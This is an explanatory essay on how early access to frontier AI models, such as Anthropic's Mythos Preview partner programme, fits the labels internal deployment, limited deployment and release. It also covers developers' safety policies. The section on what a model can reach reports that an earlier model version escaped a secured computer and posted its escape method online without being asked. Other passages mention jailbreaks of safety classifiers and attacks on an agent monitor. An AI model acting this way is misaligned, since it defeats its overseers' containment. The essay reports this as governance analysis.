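# Early access to frontier AI models and whether it counts as deployment

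## Early access and the three labels it can carry

Early access to an AI model is any use of the model by people outside the company that developed it, before the company opens it to the public or to ordinary customers. Invited testers, business partners, hired experts and government institutes have all had early access. The practice draws most attention with frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from summarising a text to writing software. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model in 2025, as was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Statutes set their own thresholds for what counts as a frontier model, usually by the amount of computation used in training.

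A model in early access is hard to classify because outsiders send it requests and act on its answers, but the public cannot buy it and may not know it exists. A developer can describe this as internal use that includes a few outsiders, as a small deployment, or as a release. Researchers who have tried to define these terms disagree about which one covers use by the outsiders.

### Between training and launch

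The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review published by the British government, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the model learns from very large amounts of text, code and images over weeks or months. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on selected examples and people's feedback, alternating training with tests until the results meet its specifications. The developer then adds an interface, tools and filters to the model to make a product, such as ChatGPT, which is built around the model GPT-4o. The last step before deployment is typically the system card, in which the developer describes how it built the model, what the model can do and how it performed in tests.

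In practice the stages overlap. Developers save copies of a model during training, called snapshots, and people start using them before training ends. Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training, according to a system card quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). An outside tester may therefore get a version that differs from the one later sold, and may get it before anyone at the company considers the model finished.

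Versions also differ in their safeguards, the measures that limit misuse and accidents. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Others are outside it, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, monitoring, and limits on who may log in. Developers also keep "helpful-only" snapshots without the usual refusals, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic tested how much such a snapshot of Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols, compared with an older Claude model or no model.

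The wait before launch can be long or short. OpenAI had GPT-4 in internal use for about six months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later. Even wide use by staff came after a check: Anthropic first set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

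### Four kinds of early access

In trusted-tester programmes, invited users try a model and report back. When OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, it gave some visual artists, designers and filmmakers access and asked them how to make the model more useful to people in their fields.

In a partner preview, selected organisations use the model for their own purposes and often pay for access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small set of cybersecurity partners access to Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan to sell the model generally, because a model so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. So access can be "early" even when no general release is planned. Delaney and Acharya had already proposed giving defenders a head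 start in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They suggested using the gap between internal and public availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could find and patch flaws before attackers had equally capable models.

External red-teamers are outside experts a developer brings in to look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had three weeks of access to GPT-5 before its launch. Red-teamers sometimes also test the systems around a model. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

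Government pre-release access lets a public body test or use a model before its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for national security risks before deployment, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found ways to bypass the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

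The same outsider can fit two of these descriptions. A security firm in a partner preview may also report weaknesses to the developer, and a government body that starts by testing a model may end up working with it.

### The labels and what hangs on them

Internal deployment, in its plainest sense, means using a model inside the organisation that developed it. Limited external deployment makes the model available to selected outsiders but not to the public. Release makes it available to anyone, or to any ordinary customer.

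The literature uses "release" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies "model release" to any arrangement that makes the base model accessible to others, even if they can only send it requests over the internet. Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic "released" Mythos Preview to its partners. Neither usage implies that the public could access the model.

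A developer's legal duties depend on the label. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They found that California and New York tie the public transparency report to external deployment, because both states' statutes define "deploy" by third-party access. For purely internal use, large developers instead send the regulator confidential risk summaries every quarter. In the EU, a developer must produce a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. A company that labels a partner preview "internal" can therefore delay a report that it would have to produce at the start if it labeled the preview "deployment".

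Safeguards also tend to depend on the label, more by custom than by law. Outside customers usually face refusals, content filters and usage limits, and the developer meters and logs their use. Staff often work with fewer restrictions, since the company knows who they are and controls the environment. Early access does not fit this pattern, because a red-teamer is an outsider who may need the less restricted version.

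The label's effect on incident reporting varies by jurisdiction. Reports under the California and New York statutes must state whether an incident was associated with internal use. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if it never reaches the market, so the label matters less there.

### The dispute over "exclusively"

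*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Much of the research literature starts from this definition, and Meta has adopted similar wording in its safety framework. The paper covers the governance of systems more advanced than today's, which Stix and colleagues expect companies to deploy internally first.

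Kwon and Casper keep the word "exclusively" and give the fullest case for treating internal systems as a separate category. Such systems often run with reduced safeguards and with permissions no customer gets, such as writing to experimental code or launching training runs. Staff can change the model's standing instructions and connect it to other AI systems. The work also carries higher stakes, because it may include designing the next model or analysing detailed user data. Outsiders cannot see internal systems, so these systems do not receive the user reports, press coverage, independent research and scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does, and regulators learn only what the company tells them.

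Visibility is the best argument for a hard boundary, because outside users can notice things and talk about them. The argument is weaker for early access than for sales, because testers may have signed confidentiality agreements, and the public and the regulator may still see nothing of what they notice.

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) uses a broader definition of internal models, which Pistillo quotes as those open only to employees "and perhaps to a few external experts given access by the company". Its main concern is that models months ahead of the public frontier will attract thieves and saboteurs, including hostile states. The broader definition fits this concern because giving a few vetted experts access doesn't make a model much less secret or less attractive to thieves.

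The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, describes internal deployment as deployment for use by the system's developer, and external deployment as deployment "either publicly or to private customers". One private customer is therefore enough to make a deployment external. The report focuses on how a system gets into real use, and a business can run a customer-service chatbot on another company's model without the public having direct access to that model. The 2026 edition keeps the same division. Charnock and colleagues list the 2025 report among the sources of the "exclusively" definition, but the report's passage on deployment does not contain that word.

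Charnock and colleagues call a model internally deployed if it works inside the company on "privileged tasks", even if outsiders can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operations, such as AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They argue that outside availability makes no difference to most of the risks. If a model that writes training code for its successor went on sale, a definition that required exclusive internal use would no longer cover it from launch day, although it would have the same access to the training pipeline as the day before, and the same mistakes or sabotage would be possible. For models that only, or almost only, the developer can use, Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate term, "unreleased models".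 These pose an additional danger because outsiders cannot easily judge how capable they are or how much harm a thief could do with them.

METR's work in early 2026 supports the view that internal deployment doesn't require exclusive access. Charnock and colleagues report that four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their strongest in-house models so that it could assess the risks of internal deployment across companies. If internal deployment required exclusive access, giving METR access would have ended the internal deployment it was there to assess.

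Delaney and colleagues take a partly similar approach. Their term "internal use" covers unreleased models and released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. It excludes a public model that staff use in its ordinary form, though Charnock and colleagues would count that model as soon as it did privileged work.

### One red-teamer, two weeks

An outside red-teamer might get two weeks with a snapshot before launch, working under contract, reaching the model through an account on the developer's servers, and reporting only to the developer. During the same two weeks, the developer's engineers might use the snapshot to write training code.

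If "exclusively" is read strictly, the model stops being internally deployed when her account opens and becomes so again when it closes, even though nothing changes for the engineers. Stix and colleagues wrote "for the developing organization", which allows a looser reading: she is working for the developer, so her use is arguably the developer's own. Kwon and Casper wrote "within", which is harder to read that way. They also define external deployment as making a system available to customers or the public. She is neither, so on their wording her two weeks of access are neither internal nor external deployment. Their reasons don't settle the matter either, because if she has a helpful-only snapshot, its configuration looks internal, but her metered and logged account looks like a customer's.

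For Acharya and Delaney, the model clearly remains internal, because she is an external expert to whom the company gave access. Programmes become harder to classify as they grow, because "a few" doesn't specify a number and a partner's ordinary employees may not have relevant expertise. Mythos Preview, for example, went to a small set of partners, but each partner is an organisation with its own staff.

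She is probably not part of any external deployment as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because she buys nothing and testing comes before deployment. This is uncertain, because a table in the 2025 edition describes deployment as making the system available "for others to use", and "others" includes her. The answer would be clearer if her employer paid for access and used the model in its own business. The employer would then be a private customer and the deployment would be external, even if only a few accounts were open.

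Charnock and colleagues would count the snapshot as internally deployed because the engineers are using it to write training code, which is a privileged task. Her access doesn't affect that label, which applies before she arrives, while she is there and after the public launch. If the snapshot performed no privileged task, it would not count as internally deployed, even if no outsider had ever used it. Their list of privileged tasks includes "model evaluations", but this means evaluations that a model carries out, so the model she is testing does not perform a privileged task merely by undergoing the test.

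Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because Charnock and colleagues classify models by the work they do inside the company, while the others classify access by who has it or whom it serves. The same snapshot can be internally deployed in the first sense and externally deployed in the second at once, and a developer may have to account for both. Charnock and colleagues have the better argument about what happens inside the company. But they don't classify outsiders' access, and anyone who has to label an access programme still needs a boundary between insiders and outsiders. The Safety Report supplies one for paying customers, and Acharya and Delaney supply one for a small number of expert testers. Neither clearly covers an unpaid partner that uses the model in its own business.

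## The facts to establish about an access programme

The definitions differ on the red-teamer because each depends on a different fact about her, such as whom she works for, whether she pays, or how many others have the same access. So it makes sense to collect the facts about a programme before choosing a label. The table lists the seven facts to establish, in order. The developer can settle most of them from its records, but an outsider judging its classification usually has only the public documents.

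| Fact | Records that settle it | Public documents that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives access | Access agreements, list of accounts | Launch announcement, system card |
| For what purpose | Terms of use, statement of work, usage logs | System card, partners' own accounts |
| Which version, with which safeguards | Snapshot and filter settings for each account | System card |
| What the model can reach | Network rules, tool permissions, activity logs | Risk report |
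| On what commercial terms | Order forms, credits, invoices | Price list |
| In which countries | Users' addresses, login records | Launch announcement |
| How many users, for how long | Opening and closing dates of accounts | Launch announcement, cloud provider's model page |

### Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour alignment review that the company held, for the first time, before letting staff use the model widely. During the review, only a small testing group could use the model, and it was not available in the company's agentic tools, in which a model runs commands and edits files by itself. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going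 ahead. The first early version went into internal use on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

People outside Anthropic had access to the model before the public knew its name. Anthropic gave it to external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The research organisations METR and Epoch AI both tested it before the announcement. Some businesses also had access. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published on 26 March after an accidental data leak, reported that the company had begun testing with "early access customers". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the same sequence without dates, with internal use first and then access for "a small set of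 external customers" under a limited research access programme.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The 11 outsiders are the cloud companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Access began before the announcement on 7 April, as many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks".

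On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total from roughly 50 partners to about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and offered it as an upgrade to everyone who had the earlier model.

### An invented case for contrast

In this invented case, a developer gives three outside red-teamers two weeks of access to a model snapshot with its refusals removed. They are unpaid volunteers and use the model for free. Each signs an agreement to look for ways the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to report only to the developer. They work from California, through three named accounts on the developer's servers. The model can exchange text with them but has no internet access and no tools. The accounts close on the fourteenth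 day.

### Who receives access, and why

An outsider who does a task for the developer can arguably fall within internal deployment, at least if "for the developing organization" is read in its looser sense. A company that uses the model for its own purposes is much harder to include. The agreement with each recipient is the best evidence of which case applies, because public documents describe the recipients loosely. In its April documents, Anthropic referred to external testers, external pilot users, external customers and launch partners. These could be four groups or the same firms under several names, and only the agreements and account lists would show which.

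A participant could have its account with a cloud company rather than with Anthropic, in which case a list of Anthropic's direct accounts would miss it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and their platforms also offered Claude Mythos Preview to other participants. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), access was limited to an "initial allow-list of organizations", which AWS account teams would contact directly.

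In the hypothetical case, three names and three agreements are enough to answer the question. The volunteers look a little less like staff because they are unpaid, but they are still doing a job the developer set.

Purpose should be checked separately, because a restriction on use can look like a testing arrangement. Anthropic provided Mythos Preview to partners for defensive cybersecurity only, which limited their field of work but didn't make them testers of the model. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, examine compiled programs without seeing the source, secure the devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points). A partner doing this work is securing its own business, whereas the red-teamers produce only a report on the model. Terms of use and statements of work record the intended purpose, and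 usage logs record what people actually did.

### Which version, and what it can reach

Outsiders may not have the version that the system card mainly describes. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, received an earlier version of Mythos Preview, not the final one. Anthropic also shared earlier versions with some external pilot users. All the severe incidents it observed involved earlier versions, which predated some of its most effective training against such behaviour. Someone classifying the pilot would need to know which version each user had and when, since a finding about the final model may not hold for an earlier one.

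Safeguards can also differ by subject. For Glasswing partners, Anthropic monitored for cyber misuse without blocking exchanges, but kept its chemical and biological classifiers on the model. The red-teamers' snapshot does not refuse any requests. Reduced safeguards can make a programme look internal because they are common inside a developer, but in both of these cases the users are outsiders. Reduced safeguards are better evidence of how much protection the access needs than of how to classify it.

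Which systems the model can access and change matters more to whether the programme counts as deployment. A model that can change live systems is doing real work, even if the contract calls the arrangement a preview. Inside the company, this access also determines whether the model performs what Charnock and colleagues call privileged tasks. Anthropic reports using Mythos Preview across research, model training and security, extensively as an autonomous agent, though without permission to manage access controls. The model was therefore internally deployed under Charnock and colleagues' definition.

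Establishing what a model can reach requires checking activity logs as well as permissions. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The computer was meant to reach only a few predetermined services. Anthropic found that the model gained broad internet access, sent the message and, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. A list of permitted connections would have understated the model's reach.

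When outsiders use a model, the developer may not control the whole environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asked every outside tester of an unreleased model with weakened cyber safeguards to agree to certain practices, because incidents it had reported took place in third-party environments. Even in the invented case, where the model has no tools, if a red-teamer copies code the model wrote and runs it on her laptop, that code can reach whatever the laptop can reach.

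### Money, countries and numbers

The *International AI Safety Report* counts a deployment as external even if it has only one private customer, so whether a partner is a customer can decide how its access is classified. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and the additional participants. After the research preview, it would charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). Partners therefore began with free use of a service that had a published price, which looks more like a promotional offer to a customer than like the red-teamers' unpaid testing.

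If a partner used the model in its own business but never used up its credits, its invoices would show no payment, and the classifier would have to judge by purpose instead.

The users' countries matter because the statutes apply by place, and the EU's main duties depend on access to the Union market. The location of the servers is a poor guide to the location of the users. AWS offered Mythos Preview from Virginia at launch, and AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists Melbourne as well. By June, the new partners alone came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic did not name the countries, so a regulator would need the partners' addresses. It would also need their login records, because a large company's staff may log in from countries where it has no headquarters. The volunteers' location is California, unless one of them opens her account while travelling elsewhere, such as in Lisbon.

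The number of people with access helps show how far a programme has moved from the "few external experts" that the broader definition of internal models allows. Anthropic's figures for Glasswing count organisations, not users. On 6 October, the company launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for weaker cyber safeguards, and moved existing Glasswing members to its Specialized Access tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* caps that tier at 25 approved users per organisation. If all of the roughly 200 organisations used their full allowance, about 5,000 people would have access.

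To establish how long a programme lasts, we need to know when access starts and ends. AWS classes Mythos Preview as a preview but gives its end of life as no sooner than 7 April 2027, a year after launch. The start date can also matter, and here it is uncertain because the partners started early. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the launch partners' access may already have been a public deployment under Anthropic's own safety policy, which would have made a risk discussion due earlier. That argument depends on what "publicly deploy" means, but nobody can assess it properly without knowing when each partner's account opened.

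### How the fact-finding goes wrong

Mixed purposes are the most common difficulty, because organisations rarely keep testing apart from their other work. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, among the external testers. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 "while testing Mythos Preview", so it was learning about the model and repairing its own product at the same time. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent wire transfer of $1.5 million, which is security work but different from scanning code for flaws. It is safer to record each use separately than to classify them all by the programme's main purpose. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, for example, need their own label even if its reports to Anthropic count as testing.

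A trial can become production use without anyone signing a new contract. By June, many Glasswing partners were using the model to write patches and to check software before releasing it. Once a company runs such a check on every release, the model is part of how it makes its product. The access will still be labelled a research preview on the sign-up form, so the useful dates are in the engineering records, such as when the partner first shipped a patch the model had written or first connected the model to a live system. The invented case could change in the same way. If a volunteer who works for a bank uses her account in the second week to review the bank's payment code, she is using the model for her employer, and an agreement that mentions only biological weapons no longer describes what she does.

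Access can extend beyond the organisation that signed for it if, for example, a partner hires a security firm whose staff work through the partner's account. Under the October terms of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply for themselves. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only people from the team named in its application. Using the model to serve customers requires separate approval. These terms came six months after Glasswing began, so they don't show what the first partners could do in April.

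The same terms distinguish using a model from receiving its results. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff operate the model, and the customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed. The customer never sends the model a request or sees its raw output. By that measure, the firm has access but the customer does not. The distinction also matters when counting Mythos Preview's users. Anthropic used the model to scan open-source software, and six independent security research firms assessed most of the 1,752 serious findings that had been checked by 22 May. The firms needed the findings for that work, but not necessarily the model, and counting everyone who handled the results would overstate the number of users.

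Another mistake is to keep an old classification after a programme has expanded under the same name. By June, the number of organisations in Glasswing had roughly quadrupled. The June entrants included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, fields barely represented in the first group, and each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Anyone who had described the programme in April as a small group of software companies needed to update at least the count and the list of countries.

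The upgrade of 9 June replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which was 60% cheaper, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic required all Mythos 5 traffic to be retained for 30 days. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale that day with stronger safeguards. Partners who had been using a model that ordinary customers could not buy were now using a less restricted version of one that anybody could buy.

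Access can shrink as well. After a US export-control directive suspended use of Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations, so the list of countries from early June no longer applied. By November the model on offer was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 and $40 per million tokens, with access through verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. A classification of Glasswing therefore needs a date and a model name, and a change in either is a reason to check the seven facts again.

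## How developers have classified their own programmes

Anyone who knows the seven facts about a programme can compare them with the label its developer uses. The label usually comes from the developer's safety framework, which explains how the developer will assess and limit the worst risks from its models. Frameworks are voluntary, but GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes them in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for California's and New York's statutes and for the EU AI Act.

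### Finding the label in a framework

Neither Anthropic's nor Meta's framework has a chapter on early access, so a reader has to find the word that triggers each duty, which may be "deploy", "release" or "generally available". Definitions are often in an appendix or a footnote. If the word isn't defined, the best evidence is how the company uses it elsewhere, especially in system cards, where it applies the framework to a real model.

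The version of the policy in force also matters, because Anthropic put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The launch partners for Mythos Preview probably got access under version 3.0, weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April under version 3.1.

At both Anthropic and Meta, someone inside the company decides whether an unclear case counts as deployment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's policy and checks major contracts against it, including deployment partnerships. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves each deployment.

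Developers' labels also mix two properties of a programme. "Public", "limited" and "general" describe how many people can use a model, while "experimental", "preview" and "final" describe how finished it is. Developers can open an unfinished model to everyone or restrict a finished one to a few people.

### Anthropic's policy: "publicly" or "internally" deployed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the danger from Anthropic's models as a whole and covers every "publicly deployed" model. It covers an "internally deployed" model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models in an earlier report. These risks are high-stakes misalignment, where an AI system with access to sensitive assets commits sabotage, and automated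 research, where AI does the work of top research teams. Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model when it publicly deploys it, if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis of an internally deployed model within 30 days of determining that the model poses misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those already analysed.

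Anthropic doesn't define "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed" anywhere in the policy. In Project Glasswing, dozens of outside companies used a model that the public could not, which fits neither phrase well. Three readings are possible:

- If the partners' access is public deployment, Anthropic owes an analysis when access begins, provided the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors.
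- If it is still internal deployment, Anthropic owes an analysis only after making the determination about misalignment or automated research.
- If it is neither, Anthropic owes nothing for the partners' access itself, though the model may still qualify because of what staff do with it.

The second reading has an odd result for weapons risks, because the policy's internal trigger no longer covers them. In version 3.0, the trigger referred to all the policy's capability thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, but in version 3.4 it names only misalignment and automated research. Leaving weapons out makes sense when only staff use the model. Anthropic argues in the 2025 entries of its change log that the biological threat comes mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a company's few employees add little to it. This argument is weaker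 for Glasswing, which included roughly 50 outside organisations at its launch, each with its own staff.

According to the change log, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, set a safeguards standard that grouped "deployments to sufficiently trusted users" with internal use and safety testing. All three needed access controls and monitoring, while general-access systems had to pass intensive red-teaming. Glasswing's partners would have been grouped with internal use, which is some evidence of how to classify them. But the standard covered safeguards, not reporting, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The change log entries since then mention "minor terminology changes" but no definition of either phrase.

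The text of Anthropic's policy divides deployed models into public and internal, but the company's public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) describes Risk Reports as covering "all our deployed models", without that division. Under the log's description, a partner preview could not be left out for being neither public nor internal. The policy's own text carries more weight than a one-line summary, though.

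### What "release" means in the Mythos Preview card

The system card for Mythos Preview uses the word "release" in at least two senses. In the section on its decision process, Anthropic writes that it decided to "release the model to a small number of partners". In a footnote to a later section, it states that "the model has not been released". It explains there that it renamed the later section because the title used in earlier cards, "Release decision process", no longer seemed right. Yet the section on the decision to give partners access still has that title.

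The two statements are compatible if the footnote means general release, which is the most likely reading. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the card that it chose not to make the model generally available, and that the model is "being released only to a small number of users". Still, someone who quotes only one of these sentences could use the card to support either label.

Another footnote states that the decision to withhold the model from general sale did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. This fits the policy's thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its skill at cyberattacks, for which the policy has no threshold of its own. The policy would have allowed general sale, so the restricted access is little evidence of how the policy classifies the model.

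Anthropic's wording for early versions is even looser. It calls one early version "internally-deployed" in a passage of the card quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, although it also shared early versions with outside pilot users. It is unclear whether the pilot users received that version. If they did, Anthropic was using the term for a model that a few outsiders could also use, much as Charnock and colleagues do.

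By June Anthropic used "release" more consistently for partner access. In the card for the next generation, the company writes that it is "releasing" the model in two forms, one for general use and one for a small number of trusted partners. On the Mythos 5.2 product page, it explains that it developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities "more broadly", which implies that the partners had already received a narrower release.

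Outside readers have used "release" in the narrow sense of making a model available to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release to the public at all. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution, without knowing quite what the model could do, whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific danger. OpenAI announced Sora when only testers could use it, so an announcement does not reliably show that a developer has released a model.

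### Did the launch partners' access count as public?

The undefined phrases have led to a dispute over Mythos Preview. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* starts from a paragraph of the system card in which Anthropic cites its duty to publish a discussion of risks when it "releases" a significantly more capable model, then states that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. The policy's wording is "publicly deploy". The post infers that, in Anthropic's view, a public deployment had taken place by 7 April.

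The public could not use the model on that date, so this reading has to count access for selected organisations as "public". But some of the launch partners had already been using the model for weeks, and Anthropic did not publish its discussion until 7 April. The post finds no principled definition that would include the roughly 40 additional organisations but exclude the launch partners, and it concludes that the discussion was probably late.

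In the comments on the post, one reader replies that a natural test of public deployment is whether a member of the general public can use the model. By that test, Anthropic had no deadline to meet. The commenter suspects that the paragraph in the card came from an earlier card, or from a draft written when the company still planned a wider release. Others reply that the policy would then have rules for internal use and general availability but none for what Anthropic did. One complains that Anthropic has a pattern of implying a commitment and later retreating to a weaker reading of it.

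The post also considers the 30-day duty for internal models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If Anthropic had determined within about the first two weeks that the model posed significant new risks, its discussion would have been due before 7 April. The author does not decide whether Anthropic breached this duty, partly because the company rated the misalignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a significant increase. He also notes that the policy sets no deadline for making the determination.

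The post's charge of a breach is weak because it treats one paragraph of a system card as a definition. The ordinary meaning of "publicly" favours Anthropic. The post is much more convincing about the gap in the policy. Version 3.4 of the policy came out three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and it still doesn't define public deployment or specify when the company must make its determination about an internal model.

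Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in its latest Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it compares the model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If Anthropic has published a risk analysis of a partner-only model, this rule does not require a separate analysis for a public version that is not significantly more capable.

### Meta's five types of deployment

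Meta, by contrast, defines its terms. An appendix to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from 7 April 2026, lists five types of deployment. The main public document under the framework is the preparedness report, Meta's counterpart to a system card. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

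| Type | Who gets the model | Public preparedness report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Meta personnel exclusively | None; summaries of internal risks go to authorities "as appropriate" |
| Limited deployment | A limited set of vetted outside parties, who get a final version | No trigger of its own |
| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of product users, before broad availability | None at this stage; a preliminary assessment comes first if the model is likely to be more capable in risky areas |
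| Closed release | Users of Meta's products, widely | Yes |
| Open release | Outside researchers and developers, who get the weights | Yes |

Under these definitions, a partner preview of a finished model becomes a limited deployment as soon as the first partner logs in, regardless of what "public" means. Meta's rules on safeguards then apply, because they cover deployment in general. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will deploy it only with measures that reduce the risk.

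Meta promises a public preparedness report for each closed or open release, but not for limited deployment, and its summaries for authorities concern internal use. A partner preview could therefore run for months without either document, although Meta may publish a report whenever it thinks one appropriate. If a release followed, its report is supposed to include evidence from earlier deployments, so the public would learn about the preview's risks afterwards. If Meta had run a programme like Glasswing with no general release planned, its framework would not clearly have required a public document like the card Anthropic published.

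The words "final version" create a smaller gap. A partner that gets an unfinished snapshot is not Meta personnel, so its access is not internal, but it isn't limited deployment either because the snapshot is not a final version. Meta writes that deployment "may include" the five types, which leaves room for others.

Outside red-teamers probably fall under development in Meta's framework. Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment or release, and its definition of evaluation includes red-teaming. The three volunteers in the invented case would therefore be taking part in development, whichever snapshot they had. This answer is clearer than the one in the research literature. It depends on the purpose of the access, so it would no longer apply to the volunteer who used her account to review her bank's payment code.

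In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta treated internal deployment, limited release and full release as three kinds of "planned release". Version 2 uses "deployment" as the general term and keeps "release" for the two widest types, though its definition of limited deployment still begins with the word "releasing". Meta warns that companies and regulators have not agreed on these terms and that it may revise them.

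### Google and the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute in 2025 was about how finished a model was. The company announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and labelled it "experimental". 9to5Google's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users* reports that the model was at first available in the Gemini app to paying subscribers, at $19.99 a month in the United States. Four days later, Google began extending it to the app's free users.

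Google released Gemini 2.5 without a model card, its term for a system card. Within days, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* and called the launch "a rather widespread release" for something marked experimental. Google's Tulsee Doshi told the news site TechCrunch that the company had published no card because the release was experimental. All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, which retells that interview, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta routinely published safety reports with new models. Google had been among the first to argue for model cards, in a 2019 research paper.

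On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics had accused Google of breaking public commitments it had made at a meeting called by the Biden administration in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. By then Google had changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview". Google wrote that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that it would publish separate reports on tests for dangerous capabilities. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the six-page card's information on safety testing "meager".

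Two days later, Gülen (2025) reported similar complaints in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. He noted that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. He called the 16 April document a technical report, but Google said it was only the model card and that the report was still to come.
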